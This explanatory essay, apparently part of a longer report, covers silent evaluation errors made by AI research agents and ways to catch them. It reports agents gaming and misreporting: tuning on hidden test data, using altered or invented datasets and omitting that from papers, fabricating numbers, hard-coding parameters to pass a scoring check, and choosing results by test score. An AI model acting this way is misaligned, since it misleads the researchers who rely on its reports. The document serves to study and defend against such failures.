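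The instruction was less reliable with the older models that Bao and colleagues tested in August. Even with it, DeepSeek-V3 leaked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't leak with or without the instruction, but that test was much smaller and was run in a chat window.

Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance is 2.5% when *p* is about 31%, so the usual 95% confidence interval for zero out of ten is 0% to 31%.

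The apparent size of a leak depends on the metric. Bao and colleagues used *AUROC*, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. They also used *AUPRC*, which reflects how many of the patients with high predicted risks died and is more sensitive when deaths are rare. On real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, leakage raised AUROC by only 0.07 but AUPRC by 0.38. An auditor looking for suspiciously high AUROC scores could easily have missed the leak.

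### How the method of an audit affects the count

Some audits design a task so that certain errors show up in the scores. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out research and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that the language models couldn't have seen before, in which a hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two classes. They then secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, and a score well above that would suggest it had seen the test labels.

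Luo and colleagues examined 20 runs each by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and found no case of training on the test data. But in seven of the 40 runs, two by Agent Laboratory and five by The AI Scientist v2, the system used only part of the data or made up its own dataset. Three of these seven runs scored 100% and another scored 97.48%. The resulting papers sometimes didn't mention the change. Both systems date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

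The trap catches only errors that push a score above the ceiling. One Agent Laboratory run on a made-up dataset scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the score alone would not have revealed the change. Another run scored 71% on part of the data, which could be luck, since scores vary more on a smaller sample.

The trap also doesn't detect errors that lower a score. Five of Agent Laboratory's runs scored within half a percentage point of 50%, the score expected from guessing. Either a bug or a failure to learn the rule could explain these scores, and Luo and colleagues didn't count the runs as suspicious.

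Reading the code and logs can reveal more kinds of error, but the auditor must then decide how to classify them. Fei and colleagues had an AI judge sort the problems in 800 research runs into 45 categories. One category combines data leakage with tuning a solution to the scoring program, and the judge found it in 81 runs (10.1%). For example, an agent working on detecting network attacks sent 128 submissions to the scoring service and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test data.

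The 10.1% rate may understate the problem for tasks with an explicit target to optimise. Only 30 of the 100 tasks had one, which gives 240 runs across the eight agents. If all 81 cases came from those runs, the rate among them would be 34%.

Other evaluation errors appear under different names. In one run, the agent had to classify signals and created artificial ones with the formula

*V*(*t*) = *A*(e^(−*t*/*τ*₂) − e^(−*t*/*τ*₁)).

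Each class had its own range of values for *A*, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, and the agent added noise. It then fitted the same formula to each noisy signal before classifying it, which raised accuracy from 40% to 68.8%. The agent took this as support for the method in the original paper, which had reported the same gain of 28.8 percentage points.

Fei and colleagues call this a data leak because the fit recovers the values that define the classes. They put it in the category "right for the wrong reason", which has 350 runs (43.8%), but another of their categories, "circular validation", seems to describe it better. The fit as they describe it uses only the signal, not its label, and removing noise with a known formula is legitimate. The accuracy may well be correct for the artificial signals. The mistake was to treat it as evidence about real signals, which may not follow the formula.

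In a third case, an agent was measuring the error of a weather model called Aurora when its code crashed because two arrays had different shapes. The agent fixed the numerator of the RMSE formula but not the denominator, which used the number of latitudes (121) instead of longitudes (240). This inflated every RMSE by √(240/121) ≈ 1.41, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. Aurora still ranked ahead of the conventional forecast, whose error was inflated by the same factor. Fei and colleagues classify this case as a "cascading error", so it isn't in their count of leaks or metric problems. A run can fall into more than one of their categories, so adding up the counts wouldn't give the number of runs with evaluation errors.

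The judge also had to meet a quota of problems. A checking program normally rejected its report on a run if it listed fewer than 28, and the next attempt had to list at least five more than the last. The quota's effect is limited because every problem needed specific evidence and not every one had to fit a category. In a sample of 50 runs, 85% of the judge's category labels matched those of human experts, and it found 81% of the labels the experts assigned. But Fei and colleagues don't report these figures for each category, so the rate for leakage alone could be much less accurate. Their counts are probably more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often a typical experiment goes wrong.

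### Misleading choices with correct scores

A system can also mislead by choosing what to measure or report, even if every score is correct. Luo and colleagues tested this by asking The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 saw the best previous score for each dataset, it picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty.

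To test for selective use of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid metrics and arranged the test data so that one gave a lower score. They ran each system 40 times. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the prompt mentioned first, even when that metric gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the requested metrics in 16 of its 40 runs. This was careless, but they found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the more flattering metric.

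The researchers found that both systems, the AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, favoured results with high test scores. They took sets of five completed experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. They asked each system to choose the best experiment, in 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 chose the one with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

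Selecting by test score favours lucky results, but the 49% measures how strongly test scores influence the system when the researchers make those scores contradict the other evidence, not the share of papers with inflated results. Test scores would seldom contradict the other evidence this much in real experiments.

### Fabrication and unfinished work

In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers (84%) failed an integrity review. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, reports that GPT-6 Astra graded each one four times against criteria that included whether the numbers in the paper matched the recorded results and whether the method it described matched the code. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research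 Papers* (2026) reports that some of the papers described experiments that were never run.

These are mostly reporting failures, so 84% is not a rate of evaluation errors. A paper could meet both criteria with a score inflated by leakage, as long as it reported the score and described the code accurately. A paper with correct scores could also fail by describing one step of the method wrongly.

The 84% also reflects a strict standard, because a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 met about 90% of the individual integrity criteria, but only four of its 15 papers met them all. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, nine would have passed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 passing papers, though it was also the judge and may have been lenient towards its own work.

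Fabricated results are much more common with some models than others. Fei and colleagues found fabricated numbers, tables or charts in 125 of their 800 runs. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each had three cases in 100 runs, while Qwen3.7-max had 36.

Unfinished work is a separate problem and is often easy to detect. It becomes a silent error only if the report presents the work as complete. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote a research plan, announced that it was stopping and ended after about 65 seconds without running any code. This would count as a visible failure because the run left no result. Incomplete work was also the largest category among the ABE-Ralph runs.

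An invalid calculation doesn't always reach the final report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents stop when an analysis no longer has valid evidence. Experts read the reports from 32 cases in which an agent should have stopped but carried on. The report relied on the invalid evidence in 17 cases, while in the other 15 the agent left the result out or used an acceptable alternative. Counting every mistake in the code would therefore overstate the number of false conclusions. In AlphaLab, by contrast, the suspicious electricity scores stayed on the leaderboard.

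### Silent errors compared with visible failures

A few studies counted both crashes and silent evaluation errors in the same set of runs. One is a small 2025 audit by Beel and colleagues, which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises.

| Study | Visible failures | Silent errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Bencsik and colleagues | 16 of 200 runs gave no valid predictions | 39 of 162 runs overstated their score by more than 0.2 |
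| Beel and colleagues | 5 of 12 experiments failed to run | 4 of 7 papers contained wrong or invented numbers |
| Zhang and Branson | None of 48 runs failed to finish | 37 of 48 runs differed from the reference on at least one measure |

In all three studies, silent errors affected a larger share of the results than visible failures did. However, the figures in the last column measure different things from study to study. Beel and colleagues' figure includes fabrication, and some of the differences in Zhang and Branson's study were harmless. The researchers also chose tasks where silent mistakes were likely or easy to measure, so these rates don't apply to machine-learning experiments in general.

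The visible failures in the table are mostly those that remained after the agents had a chance to fix their code, which may explain much of the pattern. In the earlier repair-loop example, 20 of 50 experiments crash on their first run, and about three still crash after two repair attempts. If five other experiments contain silent errors, crashes are four times as common as silent errors at first, but less common after the repairs. Hogan and colleagues could therefore be right that evaluation errors are rarer than crashes when the code first runs, even if they are more common among the finished results.

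Hogan and colleagues define an evaluation error as a mistake in the shared evaluation code, and none of these studies measures how often that code is wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes four such mistakes in widely used software, three of them in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. On a customer-service benchmark, grading errors made a general-purpose agent appear to do much worse than one designed for the task. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the three errors after outside researchers reported them.

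An audit might count such a mistake in AlphaLab's harness as one error, although it could make all 50 scores in a campaign wrong.

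## Checking the evaluation code before experiments begin

The best time to find a mistake in the harness is before the first experiment, when no score depends on it yet. In AlphaLab, the Critic and the Tester look for mistakes at this stage. They run on the same language model as the Builder, so all three may make the same mistakes.

### The Builder, Critic and Tester loop

The loop has four steps:

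1. The Builder reads the Explorer's notes on the data and writes the harness.
2. The Critic reads the code and looks for data leakage, other uses of future information, and metric errors.
3. If the Critic finds a critical problem, the code goes back to the Builder. Otherwise it goes to the Tester.
4. The Tester writes and runs a set of tests. If they all pass, the loop ends.

The Critic starts without the Builder's conversation in its context. This helps because an agent that has just reasoned its way to a wrong formula may accept the same reasoning when it rereads its code.

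The loop also ends after a maximum number of rounds. Hogan and colleagues added this cap because a language model told to find problems keeps finding them, however good the code is. They report that the loop fixed all substantive problems within 5 to 10 rounds, and that later findings were trivial. They don't give the maximum or say whether any harness reached it. If one does, the experiments may begin even if some tests still fail. It would be safer to stop at the cap and have a person read the remaining findings.

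### The traffic and exchange-rate harnesses

In the first version of the traffic harness, the Critic found two mistakes. One was in the code that selects the history a model can see. If a model asked for more hours than were available, its window could run into the hours it had to predict. For example, a model might ask for 168 hours when only 100 came before the forecast. The Builder fixed this by limiting the window:

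window length = min(requested length, available history).

The other mistake was in a secondary metric, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a model's average error by the average error of a simple forecast that repeats the value from *m* hours earlier:

MASE = mean |*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ| / mean |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ|,

where *y* is the true value and *ŷ* the forecast. The Builder had set *m* to 168 hours, or one week, but the standard benchmark uses 24. In the traffic data, hourly values have a correlation of 0.95 with those a week earlier and 0.87 with those a day earlier. The weekly forecast is therefore more accurate, which makes the denominator smaller and the MASE larger. The typical change over a given interval is roughly proportional to √(1 − correlation), so the scores would have been about √(0.13 / 0.05) ≈ 1.6 times as high as with *m* = 24.

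The Critic approved the second version. The Tester then wrote 23 tests, including a comparison with errors calculated by hand and a full run on ten sensors, and all passed the first time. The phase took about 40 minutes.

The Critic was right about both mistakes, but probably neither would have changed the leaderboard. Each sensor has about 14,000 hours of data, and the models that Hogan and colleagues describe used at most 672, so their windows would not have reached the target. The leaderboard ranked models by RMSE, so the wrong MASE would have affected only comparisons with other studies.

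The exchange-rate harness had a more serious leak. The task was to forecast eight currencies 30 business days ahead and trade on the forecasts. One feature measured volatility, or how much a price had recently varied, using the current day's closing price, which was not yet available.

Suppose the feature is the root mean square of three daily returns. The first two are +1% and −2%, and the feature's square is 14/3. As in the earlier electricity example, the model can subtract the known values to get the square of today's return:

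3 × 14/3 − 1² − (−2)² = 9.

The feature therefore shows that the price will move by 3% today, but not whether it will rise or fall. AlphaLab's trading rule used only the predicted direction, so this leak might have improved the scores only slightly. Such a small improvement would have made the leak hard to spot on the leaderboard.

The Critic found this leak, and the loop finished after three rounds. The Critic also found that the *embargo*, a gap between training and test data that helps prevent leaks, applied during training but not to the history a model received for each forecast. It rated this minor enough to leave for later. That may be right, since a real trader can also see recent prices, but the check depends heavily on how well the Critic ranks the problems it finds.

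### How well the loop works

Hogan and colleagues describe real mistakes that the Critic found in three harnesses, including the faulty comparison in the GPU-code task. They don't report how many mistakes it missed. They tested AlphaLab without its Explorer and without its playbook, but not without the Critic and Tester.

Comparing a campaign that uses the checks with one that doesn't would be difficult because a leak improves scores, so the campaign without the checks might look better. To compare them fairly, the researchers would have to rescore both campaigns' models with a separate harness that they knew was correct.

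All runs on a task shared one harness, so the five tasks that Hogan and colleagues describe provide only about five trials of the loop.

Some evaluation errors still reached the leaderboard, but they may not all be failures of the loop. Hogan and colleagues report suspicious electricity scores from GPT-5.2's campaign but none from Opus's, which presumably used a copy of the same harness. The leak was therefore probably in features that Workers wrote after the loop had finished. The smoke-test scores on the traffic leaderboard are stronger evidence of a gap in the checks, because a harness could be written to prevent a score from ten forecasts from being saved as a full result.

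More checking would be cheap, since the phase used about 0.5% to 1% of a campaign's tokens, or roughly $1 to $2 in language model fees. AlphaLab could write a second harness independently and compare the two for less than the cost of one experiment. If a harness bug would ruin a whole campaign, spending another 1% of the budget on checking is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of such a bug by more than one percentage point.

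### Tests with known answers

For some very simple models, the right score is known in advance. These provide a test oracle for the harness:

| Test | Known answer | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric calculated by hand | Errors of 3 and 4 give an RMSE of √12.5 ≈ 3.54 | A missing square root | Test data in the training set |
| Perfect predictor | Forecasts equal to the true values score 0 | Comparing forecasts with the wrong hours | A missing square root, because √0 = 0 |
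| Constant predictor | Equal probabilities for all 256 byte values score 8 bits per byte | A missing conversion to bits, which gives 5.55 | A missing division by bytes per token, if every token is one byte |
| Known baseline | Repeating last week's traffic scores 0.0287 | Scoring the wrong test period | A leak into training, because the baseline involves no training |
| Deliberately inserted bug | At least one test fails | Tests that pass whatever the code does | A kind of bug that nobody thought to insert |
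| Number of test instances | 862 sensors × 7 periods = 6,034 | Missing forecasts | The right number of forecasts for the wrong dates |

The small examples have to be chosen carefully. In the weather-model case, the agent divided by the number of latitudes instead of longitudes. A test on a grid of three latitudes and three longitudes would have passed because the two counts are equal, but a grid of two latitudes and three longitudes would have exposed the mistake.

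A separate test can detect leaked features. The tester replaces all data after the time of a forecast with random numbers and recalculates the features. Any feature that changes uses information from the future. This test would have caught the exchange-rate leak, but it would have caught the traffic mistake only if the tester had requested a window longer than the available history. A model's features can pass this test even if the model has already trained on the test data.

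Inserted bugs can also be used to estimate *d*, the share of silent errors that the checks find. If the checks catch 16 of 20 inserted bugs, *d* is about 80%, assuming that real bugs are no harder to find than the inserted ones.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) used a similar approach for a program that judged possible planets in telescope data. The final version accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates, 30 of 49 known planets from another set, and none of 80 random fakes. Testing it on both real and fake cases showed that it rarely accepted a fake but missed many real planets.

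Infinity Machine can also choose a research problem and write the scoring program for it. One agent writes the program and at least four test cases with known results, and a fixed program checks them. A second agent then tries to create invalid solutions that the scoring program accepts. In each of three runs, the second agent made 18 to 24 attempts, and the scoring program rejected all of them.

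Even so, one of the three scoring programs ranked solutions in the wrong order. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record was 180. The program calculated the score for a network with *n* comparisons as

(*n* − 175) / (186 − 175).

A network with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1, the record scored 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.36. The system would have treated the new record as a worse result and left it out of the final report. No agent found such a network, so the mistake did no harm.

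The checks missed the scoring error because they tested whether the program accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but never compared the scores of two valid solutions. A single test that a solution with 180 comparisons scored better than one with 186 would have caught it. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in a chip-design task, so it isn't unique to language models.

### Tests that share the code's mistakes

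Tests written by a language model may be wrong in the same way as its code. If AlphaLab's Tester had read *m* = 168 in the traffic harness, it could have calculated the MASE by hand with 168, and the test would have passed.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often tests written by language models are wrong. They asked four models from 2024 to write ten tests for each of several hundred short programming problems. On the HumanEval problems, about 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, but only 59% of its sets of ten were entirely correct. If the mistakes had been independent, about 34% of the sets would have been entirely correct (0.898¹⁰). The wrong answers were therefore concentrated in certain problems, as would happen if the model had misunderstood those problems.

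Wrong tests can also lead a model to break correct code. Chen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its own tests to repair its programs, the share of correct programs fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds. With correct tests, the share rose to 94.5%.

In this study, however, tests that rejected correct programs were a bigger problem than shared misunderstandings. On medium-difficulty problems from another benchmark, GPT-4o's tests rejected about 97% of its wrong programs, but also about 85% of its correct ones. In AlphaLab, a wrong test of this kind could lead the Builder to change a correct harness until it gave the wrong score.

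*TraceCoder*, a system that writes and repairs programs, also encountered incorrect tests (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a program had to print the first *N* Fibonacci numbers. For *N* = 0 it correctly printed nothing, but the test required a 0. The system could detect a wrong test when changing the code to pass it broke tests that had previously passed. This works only if other, correct tests cover the same behaviour.

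Seeing faulty code also makes a model's tests worse. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, gave five models programs with known faults and asked for tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. The researchers had removed the most obvious faults, which partly explains why both figures are low.

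Even when the models saw the description and the code in a new conversation, they detected about 13 percentage points fewer faults than with the description alone. AlphaLab's Critic has to read the code to find a leak in a particular line, but the Tester could write its tests from the definition of the metric and a list of function names, without seeing the Builder's code.

Writing more tests didn't necessarily help. When prompted to check its own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but seeing the code still made it detect fewer faults. The 23 tests that passed on the traffic harness are therefore weak evidence unless their expected answers came from somewhere other than the code.

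*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a bug misleading a model that was writing tests. A Java function was supposed to check whether two pieces of text were the same, but it returned "false" for matching text stored in different formats. A model that read the code wrote a test that expected "false". The researchers then had a model describe what the function was meant to do, and gave only that description to the model writing the test. The new test expected "true" and exposed the bug. Adding the description helped much less if the code stayed in the prompt.

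Having a different model write the tests may also help, but the evidence is less clear. Alssadi and colleagues had Grok-3-beta write the programs and DeepSeek-V3 write the tests. Ten of 30 tasks used all six repair rounds, and the researchers conclude that the independent tests exposed subtle bugs. But one of the ten only required adding up a number's digits, and another model had solved it on its first attempt in an earlier run. Incorrect tests could also explain why that task never finished.

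The best protection is to check the evaluation code against answers that don't depend on a model's understanding. A perfect forecast has an RMSE of zero even if the Tester misunderstands the formula, and a published baseline comes from people who never saw the harness. Outside information is sometimes necessary, as when choosing the seasonal period *m* in the MASE. Both 24 and 168 are reasonable for traffic data, so even a careful independent tester who doesn't check the benchmark could choose the wrong one.

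### Locking the harness

These tests apply only to the version of the harness that passed them. AlphaLab's Workers could still edit the harness during the campaign, as the indentation error showed. *ResearchGym*, a framework for testing research agents, flags unauthorized changes to evaluation code. An agent may distort its evaluation deliberately or by accident (*ResearchGym*, 2026), so the check is useful even if every agent is honest.

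Preventing agents from changing the evaluation code is better than detecting changes afterwards. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping the scoring code, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agents' workspace. The operating system then blocks any edit, whatever the agent's reason.

An agent may be able to record a wrong score even when the harness is read-only. In AlphaLab's traffic task, a Worker's own program could save a smoke-test score in the results file without changing the harness.

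A safer system accepts an experiment's output and calculates the score itself. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate trusted process loads a fixed copy of the scoring code, and nothing an agent submits counts as a score. For the traffic task, a Worker would submit 862 × 7 × 24 = 144,816 predicted values. If it submitted only ten forecasts, the process would reject them.

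The locked part also has to include every number that affects the score, such as the number of bytes per token in the language-model task. Instead of relying on a Worker's figure for this, the harness could use the length of the validation text:

bits per byte = total loss in nats × log₂(*e*) / bytes in the validation text.

The number of bytes is the same for every model, so a wrong table of token lengths could not change the score. The trusted process would still have to run the model itself and check that its tokens reproduced the full text.

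Preventing agents from editing evaluation code doesn't correct the mistakes already in it. The agents in Ganesan's system could not edit the scoring programs, but they exploited weaknesses in them four times. One task was to add ten-digit numbers with as few model parameters as possible. An agent claimed to need only one parameter when the true number was five. It had rewritten the other four as constants in the code.

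Agents can also help find mistakes in a harness they cannot edit. In another of Ganesan's tasks, two agents reported that the checking program they were given had crashed, and they worked around the problem. If a report reveals a mistake in the scoring code, whoever fixes it should rerun all the tests and rescore the earlier experiments. Otherwise the leaderboard would mix scores from two versions of the harness.

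## Finding and containing errors during a campaign

Testing the harness before a campaign can't reveal mistakes in code that Workers write later. The suspected leak in AlphaLab's electricity campaign was probably in such code, and so was GPT-5.1-mini's failed conversion to bits per byte. To find these errors, the system has to check each result as it arrives, preferably before the Strategist sees the score.

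### Checks on each result

The easiest checks are rules that an ordinary program applies to the results file. For the traffic task, a program could require 6,034 forecasts, no missing values and an RMSE within a plausible range. AlphaLab's traffic playbook included a reminder for Workers to assert the number of forecasts in their own code, but a Worker can leave the assertion out. A check in the Dispatcher, which handles every finished job, would apply to all experiments.

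A plausible range needs a lower and an upper limit on how good a score can be. The lower limit is often easy to calculate, since a language model that scores 8 bits per byte has learned nothing. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the upper limit has to come from experience. Hogan and colleagues found that by experiment 25 to 30, the best score in a campaign was typically within 5% of its final value. After that point, a new best score that beats the old one by more than 5% is unusual enough to check. GPT-5.2's unexplained traffic score of 0.01837 was 17% below that model's best score in the paper's tables, so this rule would have flagged it if it came late in the campaign.

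Scores from other models' campaigns are a poor basis for setting the limit in a range check. Claude Opus 4.6's best language-model score was 22% lower than GPT-5.2's, and there is no evidence that it was false. Range checks also miss small errors, since a leak that improves a score by 1% would stay within any reasonable limit.

A suspicious score may be correct, so the system shouldn't delete it. It can *quarantine* the score instead, keeping it on record but hiding it from the leaderboard and the Strategist until a further check clears it. AlphaLab's project board has nine columns for the stages of an experiment, but none for quarantine. Its Reporter flags suspicious scores only every 15 analysed experiments, while the Strategist makes new plans every five. A false score from experiment 16 could influence the plans made after experiments 20 and 25 before a report flagged it at 30. The score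 would stay in the ranking even after it was flagged.

The exchange-rate campaign shows that quarantine isn't always the right remedy. AlphaLab marked the two top-ranked trading strategies as unreliable in its own notes, but both kept their places in the ranking. Every strategy was tested on only five trades per currency, so removing the top two would have put a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 first on equally little evidence. Testing all the strategies for longer would have helped more.

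### Null tests

A *null test* changes the data so that the correct result is known, then runs the experiment again. Suppose a tester replaces the hourly electricity demand with independent random numbers with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Past values now contain no information about the next one, so the best forecast is always 60, and its RMSE is about 10. If a model's RMSE is much lower, the model must have had access to the values it was supposed to predict.

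This test would reveal the leaked three-hour average from the earlier electricity example, because the model would reach an RMSE of zero even on random numbers. It can also reveal a wrong metric. If the code left out the square root, a model without leaked data would score about 100 instead of 10.

The tester has to randomise the data before the code calculates the features. If the tester shuffles only the values to be predicted, after the features have been calculated, the leaked average no longer matches its target. The model then scores badly, as it would without a leak, so the leak goes unnoticed. A null test also misses some recording errors. A smoke test of ten forecasts would also score about 10, so the score would not reveal that the other 6,024 forecasts were missing.

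Each null test requires a new training run, so it makes sense to test only the leading experiments. The best traffic model took 27 minutes to train on one GPU, so five null tests of that length would take a little over two GPU-hours.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used altered data to test an agent's conclusions. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers made a null version of each dataset by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns.

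They also varied details that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, or telling the agent which answer to expect. For each dataset, they collected 100 answers on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data.

A "yes" had to pass two checks. The first required the average answer on the real data to be significantly above 50. The second compared the distribution of answers on the real data, *f*, with the distribution on the shuffled data, *g*:

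overlap = ∫ min(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) d*x*.

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common and 1 if they are distributed identically. Suppose 10% of the answers on the real data are low, 20% medium and 70% high, compared with 80%, 15% and 5% on the shuffled data. The overlap is the sum of the smaller percentages in each group, 10% + 15% + 5% = 30%. Rewolinski and colleagues required an overlap of less than 20%.

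Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on student–teacher ratios in schools, passed only the first. Its average answer was 55.8, but the overlap was 28%. A dataset on mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 10%. Judging by the average alone would have made the conclusion about student–teacher ratios look stronger than the one about mortgages, although it was less reliable.

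Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" was poorly supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, however, the agent's average answer was already "no". The checks mainly protect against relying on a single lucky run, which is a real risk because the agent could answer "yes" in one run on any of the 11 datasets. On the shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

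Asking an agent how reliable a conclusion is didn't work well. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual frequency was only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

These checks would miss many data leaks. If a column in the original table contained leaked answers, the agent would consistently find a relationship in the real data, and shuffling the columns would remove it, so the conclusion would pass both checks. The checks also take a lot of compute at 200 runs per dataset, although most of the classifications settled within five runs.

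A similar test could show whether AlphaLab's playbook reflects its results. Someone could shuffle the scores among the experiments on the leaderboard, remove the old playbook and ask the Strategist what it has learned. If it still called TFT "the clear winner", the lesson would not be coming from the scores. The test would take a few calls to a language model and no GPU time.

### Rescoring on sealed data

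A separate program can recalculate a score if the experiment saved its predictions. In the traffic task, one experiment's 144,816 predictions would take about 0.6 megabytes, so a campaign could easily keep them all. If someone writes the second program without copying the harness and the two scores differ, at least one score is wrong. Comparing the scores catches recording errors and any metric mistake the two programs don't share. It can't catch a leak, because the saved predictions already contain the leaked information.

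Finding a leak this way requires *sealed data*, which no agent can read during the campaign. For forecasting, the best choice is data from a later period. The scoring process gives the model only the history up to the time of each forecast. If a feature needs the 3 pm demand at 2 pm, the value isn't available, so the code crashes or produces a missing value, which makes the silent error visible. If the code fills the gap with zero, the forecast probably gets worse, and the sealed score reveals the problem.

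A worse score on sealed data doesn't prove that there was a leak, since the later period may simply be harder to predict. Comparing several models helps, as in this made-up example:

| Model | RMSE on the leaderboard | RMSE on sealed data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0220 | 0.0231 | 5% |
| B | 0.0223 | 0.0234 | 5% |
| C | 0.0216 | 0.0262 | 21% |

The later period seems to be about 5% harder. Model C leads the leaderboard, but its error grew four times as much as the others', so its code needs a closer look. The four years of market data that Bencsik and colleagues withheld served the same purpose.

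Sealed data become less useful each time the Strategist receives a score on them, because it can start choosing models that happen to do well on the period they cover. To limit this, the scoring process can report only pass or fail, and only for a few finalists. Ten pass/fail results carry at most ten bits of information, far less than 50 exact scores.

### ABE-Ralph's three layers

Rescoring measures how well a model predicts, but not whether it is the model the Strategist asked for. ABE-Ralph, the system that reproduces published papers, has three layers of checks for this kind of mismatch. Yu and colleagues tested the layers by removing one at a time (*ablation*). The full system scored 44.2 out of 100.

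| Layer | What it checks | What the ablation removed | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Whether the results agree with the paper's | Instructions to compare results with the contract's criteria | 43.5 (−0.7) |
| Structural | Whether the code contains the essential parts of the method | The search for reference code and the guidance based on it | 42.6 (−1.6) |
| Semantic | Whether the experiment really supports the paper's claims | Instructions to audit the work and look for root causes | 38.7 (−5.5) |

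Yu and colleagues conclude that the semantic layer matters most for containing errors. The score is a weak basis for that conclusion, because it doesn't count how many errors each layer caught:

score = 0.20 × design + 0.25 × reliability + 0.25 × rigour + 0.30 × completeness.

Reliability measures how well a run avoids crashes. Together with completeness, it makes up 55% of the score, so a check that rightly stopped a faulty experiment could lower the result. The ablation also removed instructions from the agent's prompts, so it measured how much those instructions improved the agent's work, not how many errors a checker would find afterwards. In the main comparison, the full system scored 58.8. Yu and colleagues don't explain the 14.6-point gap between that score and 44.2, though the gap is larger than any effect in the ablation.

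Their published procedure also does less than the description of the layers suggests. The quantitative check looks for the names of the expected datasets and methods in the results file but doesn't compare the numbers, and its outcome never affects the final verdict. The structural check looks for required components in the main program, so it could miss a component that the program defines but never uses. For the semantic check, Claude reads the paper's claims and the agent's report, but not the code and logs, which the main text says this layer also checks.

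### Reviewing reports and reviewing code

A reviewer that sees only a report is unlikely to find an error that the report doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues tested this with a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The classifier looked for four problems in AI-generated research projects, including data leakage and misleading choices of metric. For each problem, half of the 200 test cases contained it.

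| What the reviewer saw | Problems found | Sound cases wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

The reviewer did barely better than chance with the paper alone. The improvement was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Leakage was too rare in the original projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted it by changing the code and logs. Accidental leaks may be harder to spot than inserted ones, and newer models would probably do better in both conditions.

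*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and others let 936 AI agents write and review research for twelve weeks. Referees that read only the text objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the problem. According to the agent that edited the journal the agents founded, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

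When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked benchmark answers. Removing them lowered the submission's accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

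Running a criticism as code is a good way to find out whether it matters. Another editor turned 276 referee comments into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 comments that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' severity ratings were therefore useful but far from sufficient for identifying the comments that mattered. Maier also reports that all 21 text-only reviewer setups failed a null test, a simple check with scrambled words.

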